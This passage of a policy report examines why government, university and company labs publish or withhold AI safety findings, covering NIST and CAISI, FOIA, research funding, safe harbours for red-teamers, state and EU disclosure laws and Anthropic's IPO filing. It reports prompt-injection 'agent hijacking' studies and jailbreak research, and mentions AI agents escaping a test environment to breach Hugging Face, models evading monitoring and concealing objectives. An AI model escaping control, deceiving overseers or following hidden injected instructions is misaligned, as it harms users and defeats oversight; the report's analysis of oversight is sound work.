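These explanations are compatible, since an agency that already found such reports hard to publish would have been even more reluctant to publish one just before a change of government. If WIRED's sources are right, officials were guessing what their new bosses would dislike and didn't need an order to hold the report back. They may have guessed partly wrong, because in July 2025 the Trump administration published an AI action plan that called for the same kind of red-teaming. In the same plan, however, the administration told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its framework.

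Safety could justify withholding the results, since a list of 139 working attacks would help attackers, but this defence is weaker because NIST didn't give it as a reason. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the developers could have started on repairs at once, and NIST could have published the general results without the exact prompts. NIST did publish another report from the same programme, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, about a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. That report explains how NIST ran the evaluation, which is less sensitive than a collection of exploits, but its publication shows that there was no ban on publishing anything from the programme.

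Because of the delay, people using Llama in Marathi or Gujarati had to wait about ten months, until WIRED's story in August 2025, to learn that its safeguards were weaker in those languages. So did developers who had built products on Llama.

### CAISI's mandate and its published work

CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it and changed its emphasis. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said then that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping AI systems secure (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). He did not name informing the public as one of its purposes.

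Much of CAISI's audience is inside the government. Under its old name it chaired a taskforce whose members included the Defense Department, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, according to NIST. The members agreed to run joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

The big American developers work with CAISI under agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed new agreements in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

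CAISI nevertheless published useful research in 2025 and early 2026, much of it on agent hijacking, an attack in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page so that an AI agent reading it will follow them. CAISI first published a post on how to test for hijacking, and later an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These were easier to hijack than leading American models, and attackers could trick them into sending phishing emails, running malware and handing over users' login details.

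CAISI's largest public study of this kind used data from a competition run by the security company Gray Swan. More than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* adds that attacks that worked on the more robust models usually transferred to weaker ones, but not the other way round. CAISI wrote the paper with Gray Swan, AISI and several AI companies, so the companies helped publish evidence that all the leading models tested were vulnerable. The result may have been easier for them to accept because it embarrassed every developer, and CAISI's post doesn't say which models did worst.

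This fairly open period ended in June 2026. On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before wider release. A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while they implemented the order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal's unnamed sources said one of these officials was Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The instruction came amid concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing and sharing results within the government.

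The order gave much of the new work to other agencies. Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency must develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with AI developers and researchers, so they are secret by default and disclosure has to be justified.

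Objections to the pause also came from within the president's party. Budd, a Republican, wrote to Cairncross and another White House official asking them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that open findings help American researchers and companies, and that CAISI, through its work on DeepSeek, had warned businesses away from unsafe products.

CAISI still published some findings. In July, it and AISI published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Congressman Ro Khanna (2026), a Democrat, cited this assessment in a letter to Lutnick in August. He complained that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, although it was supposed to publish such evaluations "as appropriate" under the 2025 action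 plan. He also asked why CAISI had reportedly removed documents about its testing agreements with companies.

In late 2024, CAISI, under its old name, and AISI published pre-release tests of two American models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. CAISI's later reports on DeepSeek, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are all about Chinese models. Testers would be likely to make this shift if they had become more protective of the American companies that lend them models, because they can test open-weight models such as these without anyone's permission. But CAISI also had instructions to study Chinese models, and criticising them is politically safe in Washington. The publication list can't show which of these reasons mattered most.

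CAISI is also badly placed to resist pressure. Its director Collin Burns lost the job in April 2026 after four days, and his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July. ABC News reports that two former officials said the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead to altered or muted findings, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and money. With more money, CAISI might test more models and still publish less.

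### What can freedom-of-information law extract?

Freedom-of-information laws let anyone ask a public body, including a government lab, for its records, but they don't cover a private company's own files. A request can turn up contracts, emails, lists of meetings and finished reports, often with passages blacked out. Officials don't have to run a test or write up an unfinished one in response to a request.

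The exemptions in the US Freedom of Information Act cover most of the reasons that government labs have for withholding safety findings. Agencies can withhold properly classified material, trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and internal documents that are part of making a decision. The commercial exemption became broader in 2019, when the Supreme Court ruled in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* that an agency need not show that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The ruling makes it easier for agencies to withhold information that companies give them voluntarily.

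Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 has exemptions for national security, commercial interests, policymaking and research that a body intends to publish later. Before using any of these exemptions, officials must weigh the public interest in disclosure, and a requester can appeal their decision to the Information Commissioner. In both countries, an agency can sometimes refuse even to confirm that a record exists.

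These exemptions protect some kinds of findings better than others. The classified assessments that the June 2026 order requires will be almost impossible to get. The unpublished NIST report looks easier to get because it came from a conference exercise with outside participants, though NIST might argue that it was only a draft. Neither country exempts findings because they are embarrassing, so officials who want to avoid embarrassment have to find another ground for refusing.

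The White House kept its framework for the new voluntary AI testing scheme secret even after senators pressed for information about AI oversight. It finished the framework by the deadline of 1 August 2026, but would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. Days later, five Democratic senators asked how officials judge whether a model threatens national security, as Senator Mark Warner announced in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

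Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued under the Freedom of Information Act for records on the US government's AI testing framework. In mid-September the government handed over 132 pages. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) was astonished by how quickly the government responded, but judged that the pages revealed the framework only "very partly". The government also reached an agreement with the nonprofit that month. It still declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 1 November, *White House withholds AI testing framework records* (Reed, 2026) reported that the refusal came from Cairncross's office, which withheld all 30 of its records on the framework and gave national security as one of its reasons.

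The lawsuit established that 30 records exist, which is more than outsiders usually learn about a company's unpublished work. But these records concern the rules for testing, and a request for the test results would probably meet even more resistance.

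## What shapes publication at universities?

A professor who finds that a chatbot gives dangerous advice can usually post the paper online the same day, without company or government approval. This makes university labs look more open than company or government labs, but AI companies control much of the access that academics need to make such findings.

### Careers built on papers

Academics need papers to get hired and promoted, and reporting problems with a famous product can help their careers. In 2023, Zou, Kolter and colleagues published a paper on gibberish strings that defeat chatbots' safeguards, and it became one of the best-known works on jailbreaks. Academics have less reason to write up an experiment that found nothing, because journals and conferences prefer positive results.

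Universities rarely review their staff's manuscripts. An ethics board must approve many studies of human participants before they begin, but it doesn't vet the conclusions. A company that sponsors university research often gets a month or two to check drafts for confidential information and for inventions it wants to patent. American universities usually refuse to let a sponsor block a paper, partly because US export rules exempt fundamental research only if the researchers are free to publish it. A university that accepts a veto may need a government licence before some foreign students can work with controlled technology.

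### The US rule on fundamental research

In September 1985, President Ronald Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189, which limited the American government's power over fundamental research. Officials worried that the Soviet Union was collecting American science. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research in science and engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research, so it doesn't cover a company's internal safety tests.

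Under the directive, the results of fundamental research stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work, the government must classify it. Officials can't otherwise restrict what the researchers report unless a statute allows it, so they can't simply tell a professor not to publish a paper on AI and hacking. Classifying the paper would be awkward too, since students without security clearance may have worked on it. But the directive is presidential policy, not law, so a president could withdraw it.

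Newer research security rules mostly regulate researchers' conduct rather than control their results. They include disclosure requirements, security training and bans on joining certain foreign recruitment programmes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies*. Some rules also limit whom academics can work with. AAU, an association of research universities, notes that the 2025 defence act bars Pentagon funding for universities that do fundamental research with organisations on a government list. The Pentagon has announced further annual spot checks of research awards. An American group could still publish a safety test of a Chinese model, but it might lose Pentagon money if it wrote the paper with a listed Chinese university.

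Pentagon contracts can restrict publication directly. A standard clause requires contractors to get approval before releasing even unclassified information, but exempts projects that officials have determined in writing to be fundamental research.

A US policy of May 2024 called for extra review of federally funded experiments that could make pathogens more dangerous, and that review could cover how scientists communicate their results. The policy encouraged but did not require universities to oversee AI models that might help design such pathogens. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the policy within 120 days. Rules of this kind have little effect on most academic tests of chatbots, because asking a model virology questions doesn't involve growing a pathogen.

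### What funders ask for

The US National Science Foundation expects grant holders to submit all significant findings for publication promptly. In 2022 the White House told federal agencies that, by the end of 2025, papers from research they fund should be free to read as soon as they are published. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has had a similar rule for journal articles since April 2022. These conditions make papers free to read but do little to make academics write them, because professors decide which of their findings are significant.

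The Alignment Project, a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) fund for research on making AI systems behave as intended, has less definite terms on publication. It awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round (AISI, *The Alignment Project*). Its backers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as governments and charities. When an applicant asked whether papers would need approval, AISI replied that it would decide any restrictions "on a case-by-case basis", depending on the funder and the type of project (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Projects backed by venture capital might face extra limits on commercial or sensitive information.

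Academics whose grants come from the British government have better protection. The standard agreement from DSIT, the science department that then ran AISI, has no section on approving papers. It allows research grant holders to spend the money on publishing their results and to keep the intellectual property. But either side can end the grant with 30 working days' notice, and the department can demand its money back if one of the recipient's employees "brings the Authority into disrepute". Using this clause against an accurate paper would look terrible, but a researcher who hopes for a second grant may prefer not to risk it. The other funders may use different agreements, so an academic whose grant comes from an AI company can't rely on these terms.

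Public funding can also discourage research even when no contract clause restricts it. In early 2025 the US administration began scrutinising federally funded research for words it wanted researchers to avoid. *Science under Threat?* (2026) found that economists at universities more dependent on federal money then used those words less in abstracts touching on gender, race and the environment. The effect extended to research that didn't acknowledge federal funding. The study didn't cover AI researchers, but those who study racial bias in chatbots at American universities may well depend on the same agencies and use many of the same words.

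### Findings that academics can't make

Lack of access needs a different remedy from secrecy. Better publication rules can lead to the release of withheld results, but researchers who lack access still can't run the experiments.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that some outside organisations test models before launch, but rarely more than a few weeks before. Academics mostly work with the public versions, whose safeguards make it hard to tell whether a model is unable to help with a cyberattack or merely refuses to. A university group can run a hundred scripted conversations to see whether a chatbot encourages delusions, but without user logs it can't check how often this happens to real users.

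Tests through the programming interface can also mislead. *Testing the Black Box* (2026), a paper on health chatbots, warns that they may miss the effects of account memory or of safety filters built into the consumer product. But the consumer product is difficult to test at scale, because companies use rate limits, bot detection and CAPTCHA puzzles to keep out automated visitors.

How much academics lose by staying outside depends on the question they are asking. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a model's internal activity the auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They then gave it three tasks:

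- **Measuring bias.** The auditor estimated how far a model's average predictions differed between two groups. More queries and a larger auditor helped more than inside access.
- **Catching manipulation.** The auditor had to detect when a developer had replaced a model's real answer with its answer to a different input. Inside access was decisive.
- **Spotting lies.** The auditor judged whether replies from four open-weight language models were lies. Seeing one internal layer was crucial, while more data and a larger auditor helped modestly.

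University groups can probably do decent bias audits from outside a company, but they would have trouble catching one that doctored its answers. The first two tasks used small classifiers built for the experiment, so the results may not carry over to commercial chatbots.

Companies can tightly limit even the outside investigators they let in. OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment in 2026 and breached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days investigating at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had to stick to seven agreed questions and couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report.

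Companies offer academics free credits and accounts, but a university's own bureaucracy can delay their use. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten access programmes run by companies, universities and public bodies. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access lasted. At least eight left it unclear whether a researcher could start the intended work without further action by the university. Lavinda had won 25 accounts for a research team at an American university, whose policy required a review even of free AI tools. Eighteen days after Lavinda asked for permission, the only response was an automated ticket. One case is weak evidence about universities in general, but a doctoral student with a deadline might reasonably switch to a model that needs no permission.

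### Rules against testing

Companies can forbid academics from testing a product, even one the academics have paid for. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, found that the terms of service for popular AI systems prohibited much of what jailbreak researchers do. These included systems from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the image-generation company Midjourney. The terms let developers close accounts without giving a reason, and even sue.

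Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research, though they thought OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator plagiarised. Losing an account can also halt a university group's unrelated projects that use the same model.

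Fear of suspension affects what academics study and whom they tell. Longpre and colleagues report that researchers may choose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or share sensitive findings only with close contacts. So academics hide some findings too, although nobody at their university has told them to. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, who were campaigning for better protection and might have overstated the problem. But they had all chosen to do safety research, so the sample leaves out anyone the rules had deterred completely.

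Lawsuits are a more remote danger. US law lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or get round technical locks on copyrighted works. Security researchers have long faced legal threats, and still do. *Under Pressure* (Doe and Whittaker, 2026), a survey of threats against security researchers and journalists, mentions that one of its two authors had received a legal threat letter by 15 January that year. In 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to recommend exempting AI safety research from the ban on getting round technical locks. It reasoned that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control of their own platforms, which an exemption wouldn't change.

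### Company money and joint posts

Many academics have ties to the companies they might criticise. The large majority of academic computer scientists have worked for big technology companies or received money from them, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). The paper also criticises a prominent article on AI policy for not disclosing that five of its 17 authors had company affiliations.

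Disclosure is also poor in research on social media. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) found industry ties behind half of the papers it examined, but only one in five papers disclosed any. Only about one in five looked independent of industry once the study also counted reviewers' and editors' ties. Neither study measured AI safety academics separately, and their ties could easily be closer than average because they need AI companies' models.

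A professor with a company post has a conflict of interest by definition, according to *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), but this doesn't mean the professor acts on it. One such professor is Zico Kolter, who joined OpenAI's board in 2024 while leading Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department. A company may make better safety decisions when a professor takes part in them. But professors who learn of a flaw confidentially at a company generally can't publish it through their university.

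Companies can also influence academics through data, because a group that will need a company's data again has a reason to soften its criticism of that company. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) accepts that working with industry gives academics data they couldn't otherwise get, but notes that authors vary in whether they declare this access as a competing interest.

Free cloud computing may affect which models academics study. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) analysed 104,226 scientific papers that cite AI models. Papers that acknowledged cloud credits from companies were less likely to use open-weight models, after the researchers allowed for field, year and funding source. The credits may not be the cause, since a group that already wanted to use a closed model would have reason to apply for them. The choice of model matters for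 safety research because a company can stop tests of a closed model, whereas anyone can repeat a test on a model they have downloaded.

Some companies fund safety research directly. In *Safety Research Grants*, the developer Thinking Machines offers academics and others up to six months of model access and support, with scheduled check-ins. The check-ins should help with technical problems, but they could also give the company early notice of an unwelcome result.

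Academics who avoid these ties may find it harder to get their work considered. One expert interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) suspected "some prejudice" in the AI safety community, where people think little good research has come from traditional academia.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testers

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies make two promises to researchers who test their systems in good faith. Under a legal safe harbour, a company wouldn't sue researchers who followed its disclosure rules, including protecting users' privacy and giving the company time to fix a flaw. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend their accounts and would offer an appeal if it did.

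Meta's and Anthropic's policies then gave the company the final say on whether a researcher was acting in good faith. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" opposed this and suggested that universities or other trusted bodies could vet researchers, so that a company couldn't give access only to those it favored.

After reading a draft of the proposal, OpenAI extended its existing legal protection to academic research on model safety, though the proposal's authors still found the scope of that protection ambiguous. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024) then made the case for legal protection to US policymakers in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, noting that Congress encourages companies to protect security research but not yet AI safety research.

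In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward outsiders for finding security flaws, launched a standard legal safe harbour for AI testing (HackerOne, 2026). Its legal chief told CyberScoop that the safe harbour builds on earlier efforts such as the Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop seeking charges against good-faith security researchers. The safe harbour applies only if the company whose model is being tested adopts it, and a promise not to sue won't stop an automated system from closing a researcher's account.

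Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not shelter criminals who claim to be doing research, because protection would depend on how people behaved, which they would have to justify afterwards, and criminal law would still apply. HackerOne's rules for security research similarly exclude extortion. The argument works well for the legal promise, because criminals are unlikely to care much about terms of service and those who broke the rules would get no protection.

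The technical promise is harder to defend. A company has to decide quickly whether someone asking for a nerve agent recipe is a university chemist or an impostor, and it can't take back a harmful answer. Longpre and colleagues admit that the two are hard to tell apart. Their proposal would leave the model's safeguards in place, but an impostor with a protected account would get more attempts at breaking them. Vetting by universities would reduce this risk, although criminals would then have a reason to steal vetted accounts. Misuse could also do more harm now than in 2024, because models are much better at hacking.

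Even if every company adopted both promises, academics would mostly gain safer ways to test products that are already public.

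## What must each kind of lab disclose by law?

The law requires universities and government labs to disclose very little of what they learn about AI safety. The newest disclosure laws apply to whoever trains the largest models, which in practice means companies, but companies send some of their most sensitive reports only to officials.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Many duties apply only to large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

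The law mostly concerns "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon such as a pathogen, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. It does not cover a chatbot that encourages one user to commit suicide.

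A large developer must publish a safety framework that describes how it tests for catastrophic risks, reduces them and handles incidents. It must follow the framework, review it every year and justify any material change within 30 days. By the time it releases a new model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any third-party evaluators. A system card can serve as this report. Smaller frontier developers need to publish only basic facts, such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses.

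Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must normally keep the full text for five years and describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers can see that something is missing. But the law requires only summaries of the test results, and a company doesn't have to mark what it left out of a summary. Companies must not mislead readers about catastrophic risk, though they can plead good faith.

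Other reports are confidential. Any frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Cal OES takes both kinds of report through a portal that the public can also use, according to its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.

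Few events count as critical safety incidents. Theft of a model or loss of control over it counts only if it results in injury, death or catastrophic harm. A model that deceives its developer to evade monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke such deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, for example, the law would have required a report only if their behaviour met the deception criterion. Companies do not have to report an ordinary jailbreak.

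The state can fine large developers up to $1 million per violation. Smaller frontier developers must report incidents too, but the act sets no fine for those that don't. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a renegotiated version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of California's definitions but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably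 believe so. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident, so a company might gain time by investigating slowly, which New York's wording makes harder.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on the same day and also has a 72-hour deadline. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. From 2028, a large developer must hire an auditor every year to check whether the developer has published what the law requires and followed its own framework. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. But the developer still picks the auditor, which the Federation of American Scientists objects to in today's voluntary assessments.

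The auditor can see unredacted documents and whatever else the audit reasonably requires, though the company may require the auditor to work on its premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls this a move from transparency to verification. The audit is probably the most useful of the new duties for finding hidden results, because an auditor can compare a published summary with the company's own records. But the audit doesn't cover the separate rules on reporting incidents, so an auditor might not notice that a company had failed to report one.

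### The EU AI Act

Since August 2025, EU rules have applied to the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose "systemic risk". The act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses this risk. Providers must test these models, including by attacking them, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

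A voluntary code of practice gives the details. Companies that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, but they must publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They have two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A breach counts even if nobody is hurt, so European officials should learn of some incidents that Californian officials don't. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other way that they comply.

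| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
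| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

### Why universities and governments escape

These laws apply to the organisations that develop large models, but most government and university labs only test such models. If AISI or a university group found that a commercial model could help someone make a biological weapon, none of the laws would require the lab to tell anyone.

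The New York and Illinois laws also apply only to individuals, companies and other nongovernmental organisations. California's law excludes the federal government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A federal contract that required a company to keep test results secret might therefore override its duty to publish a summary of them.

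New York exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research on AI models. California and Illinois have no such exemption, but one would make little difference. Although many large universities have revenue above $500 million, no university group appears to have trained a model with 10²⁶ operations.

The EU AI Act excludes AI used only for military, defence or national security, and models developed solely for scientific research. It could cover a public authority that put its own model on the market.

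US law requires the organisers of many clinical trials, including universities, to post their results even if the treatment failed, normally within a year of completing the main measurements. Nobody has a comparable duty to post the results of AI safety experiments.

### Reports that only officials can read

In 2025, a company that discovered a serious incident in California could keep it private. Now it must tell the state, but the public may still not find out. The California Legislature exempted incident reports and internal-use summaries from public-records requests because disclosing them could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions. New York's exemption for internal-use summaries seems to cite the wrong section of the act. A requester might challenge the exemption on that basis, but a court would probably follow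 the legislature's obvious intent.

A company can therefore be required to report a finding to a government without the finding becoming public. Officials can still investigate, warn other agencies or press the company to fix the problem, and they may forward incident reports to the federal government. But an unpublished report doesn't help a university researcher who wants to study the incident or a customer choosing between two models.

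California's emergency office must produce an annual report on the incidents it has reviewed, starting in January 2027. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029. All three reports must describe the incidents in aggregate, without naming the companies. The laws cover so few companies that officials may have to keep the details vague to avoid identifying them. Even a count alone would be useful, because outsiders almost never learn how many findings of any type exist.

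### Protection for whistleblowers

SB 53 bars frontier developers from punishing employees who report dangers, or using contracts to stop them from reporting. The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and they need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee shows in court that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also let these employees report problems anonymously inside the company and send them monthly updates on the investigation.

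The protection covers reports to California's attorney general, federal authorities, and managers or colleagues with authority to deal with the problem. It doesn't cover telling a journalist, so it wouldn't help a current employee who published an essay like David Robinson's. Illinois has similar rules. New York's act has no section on whistleblowers, so staff there must rely on general labour law. The EU's whistleblower directive, by contrast, can protect people who go public when authorities have failed to act or the danger is imminent.

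Government scientists in the US may be freer to go to the press than company researchers. Federal whistleblower law can protect a CAISI employee who tells a reporter about a danger to public safety, unless the information is classified or a statute forbids its release. One such statute makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets, and it could cover much of what CAISI learns from testing.

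### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can demand documents about incidents too small for the state laws to cover. Its investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic became public in September 2026, amid scrutiny of previously undisclosed security incidents, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026). *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reported the subpoenas on 15 October. The agency confirmed them, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News).

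Under federal law, documents that the FTC obtains by subpoena are exempt from freedom-of-information requests, so the public would probably see them only if the agency brought a case. The FTC acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, so a company that publicly promises careful testing takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises nothing. The agency has little authority over nonprofit universities or government labs.

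### What Anthropic must tell investors

Securities law, unlike most of these rules, makes companies disclose risks to the public. Before a company sells shares on a stock exchange, it must publish a prospectus that describes the material risks of investing. Anthropic submitted a draft confidentially on 1 June (Anthropic, 2026). It filed the public version, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October and listed its shares in November.

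The risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Some concern safety research. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes a warning that the company's ability to measure how well its models' goals match its own "may decline" because the models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also warned that misbehaving models could undermine its safety research, since models increasingly do that research. According to *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands* (Almazora, 2026), the filing also mentions the FTC inquiry and models that escaped testing.

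The admissions that Nolan quotes are striking, but they contain no test results, so an outside researcher couldn't use them to work out how often a model conceals its objectives. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played down the danger quite a lot and mentioned existential risk only briefly. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about the risks to everyone else.

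Chakravorti's complaint is partly about securities law itself, which exists to protect investors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might develop too fast for adequate safety measures, and that the resulting incidents, regulation or reputational harm "could adversely affect our business". California's law, by contrast, ignores falls in share prices when it counts damage.

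As a listed company, Anthropic must now publish quarterly and annual reports, and disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding it is material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. At a company worth more than $1 trillion, many safety findings would not be material. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024, in *Macquarie v. Moab*, that merely staying silent doesn't break the main rule against securities fraud, although a misleading half-truth does.

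A company can mislead investors by describing a known problem as only a possibility. In 2018 Google found that a bug had exposed users' data on its social network, Google+, and an internal memo reportedly warned that disclosure would attract regulators. Its parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risks had not materially changed. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue, and Alphabet later agreed to pay $350 million. Anthropic could face a similar lawsuit if it warned that its models might do something it knew they had already done.

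### Does liability discourage companies from looking?

Liability could make companies less willing to look for problems, since plaintiffs can use a company's own safety studies against it. SB 53 could add slightly to this reluctance, because a company must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of risk from internal use, and a company that made no assessment would have nothing to send.

Accusations against Meta provide some evidence that this happens. In 2025, current and former employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had interfered with research on children's safety in virtual reality so that the company could deny knowing about the harms. Meta rejected the accusation. New York's governor seems to have taken the general worry seriously. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) reports that she tried to reduce the liability of companies that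 report incidents by letting them argue that part of what happened was outside their control.

Anthropic has told investors that its safety stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). That risk gives a company a reason to withhold its safety findings, but not necessarily to stop doing safety research.

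Ignorance is also a weak defence in American courts. Since the asbestos cases of the 1970s, courts have held manufacturers responsible for dangers that they should have discovered by testing their products. AI companies also need many such tests to make their models work. Enforcement may even encourage disclosure. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that American industrial facilities were more likely to report their own violations of environmental law if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other action against them. But the study measured what companies reported, and a company can report more of the violations it finds while choosing not to look for others.

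The argument is probably strongest for harms such as a chatbot's effect on users' mental health, where families are already suing and the state safety laws don't require any research. It is weaker for catastrophic risks, which the EU requires companies to test for. California can also fine a large developer that skips tests it promised in its own framework, although the company decides what to promise.

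## What do the publication records show?

The law requires labs to disclose so little that outsiders comparing them mostly count what the labs choose to publish. Several groups have done this since 2024, usually by having a language model sort papers by title and abstract. Their counts are decent evidence of which safety topics company and university researchers write about, but much weaker evidence of what either group doesn't publish.

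### Five companies and six universities

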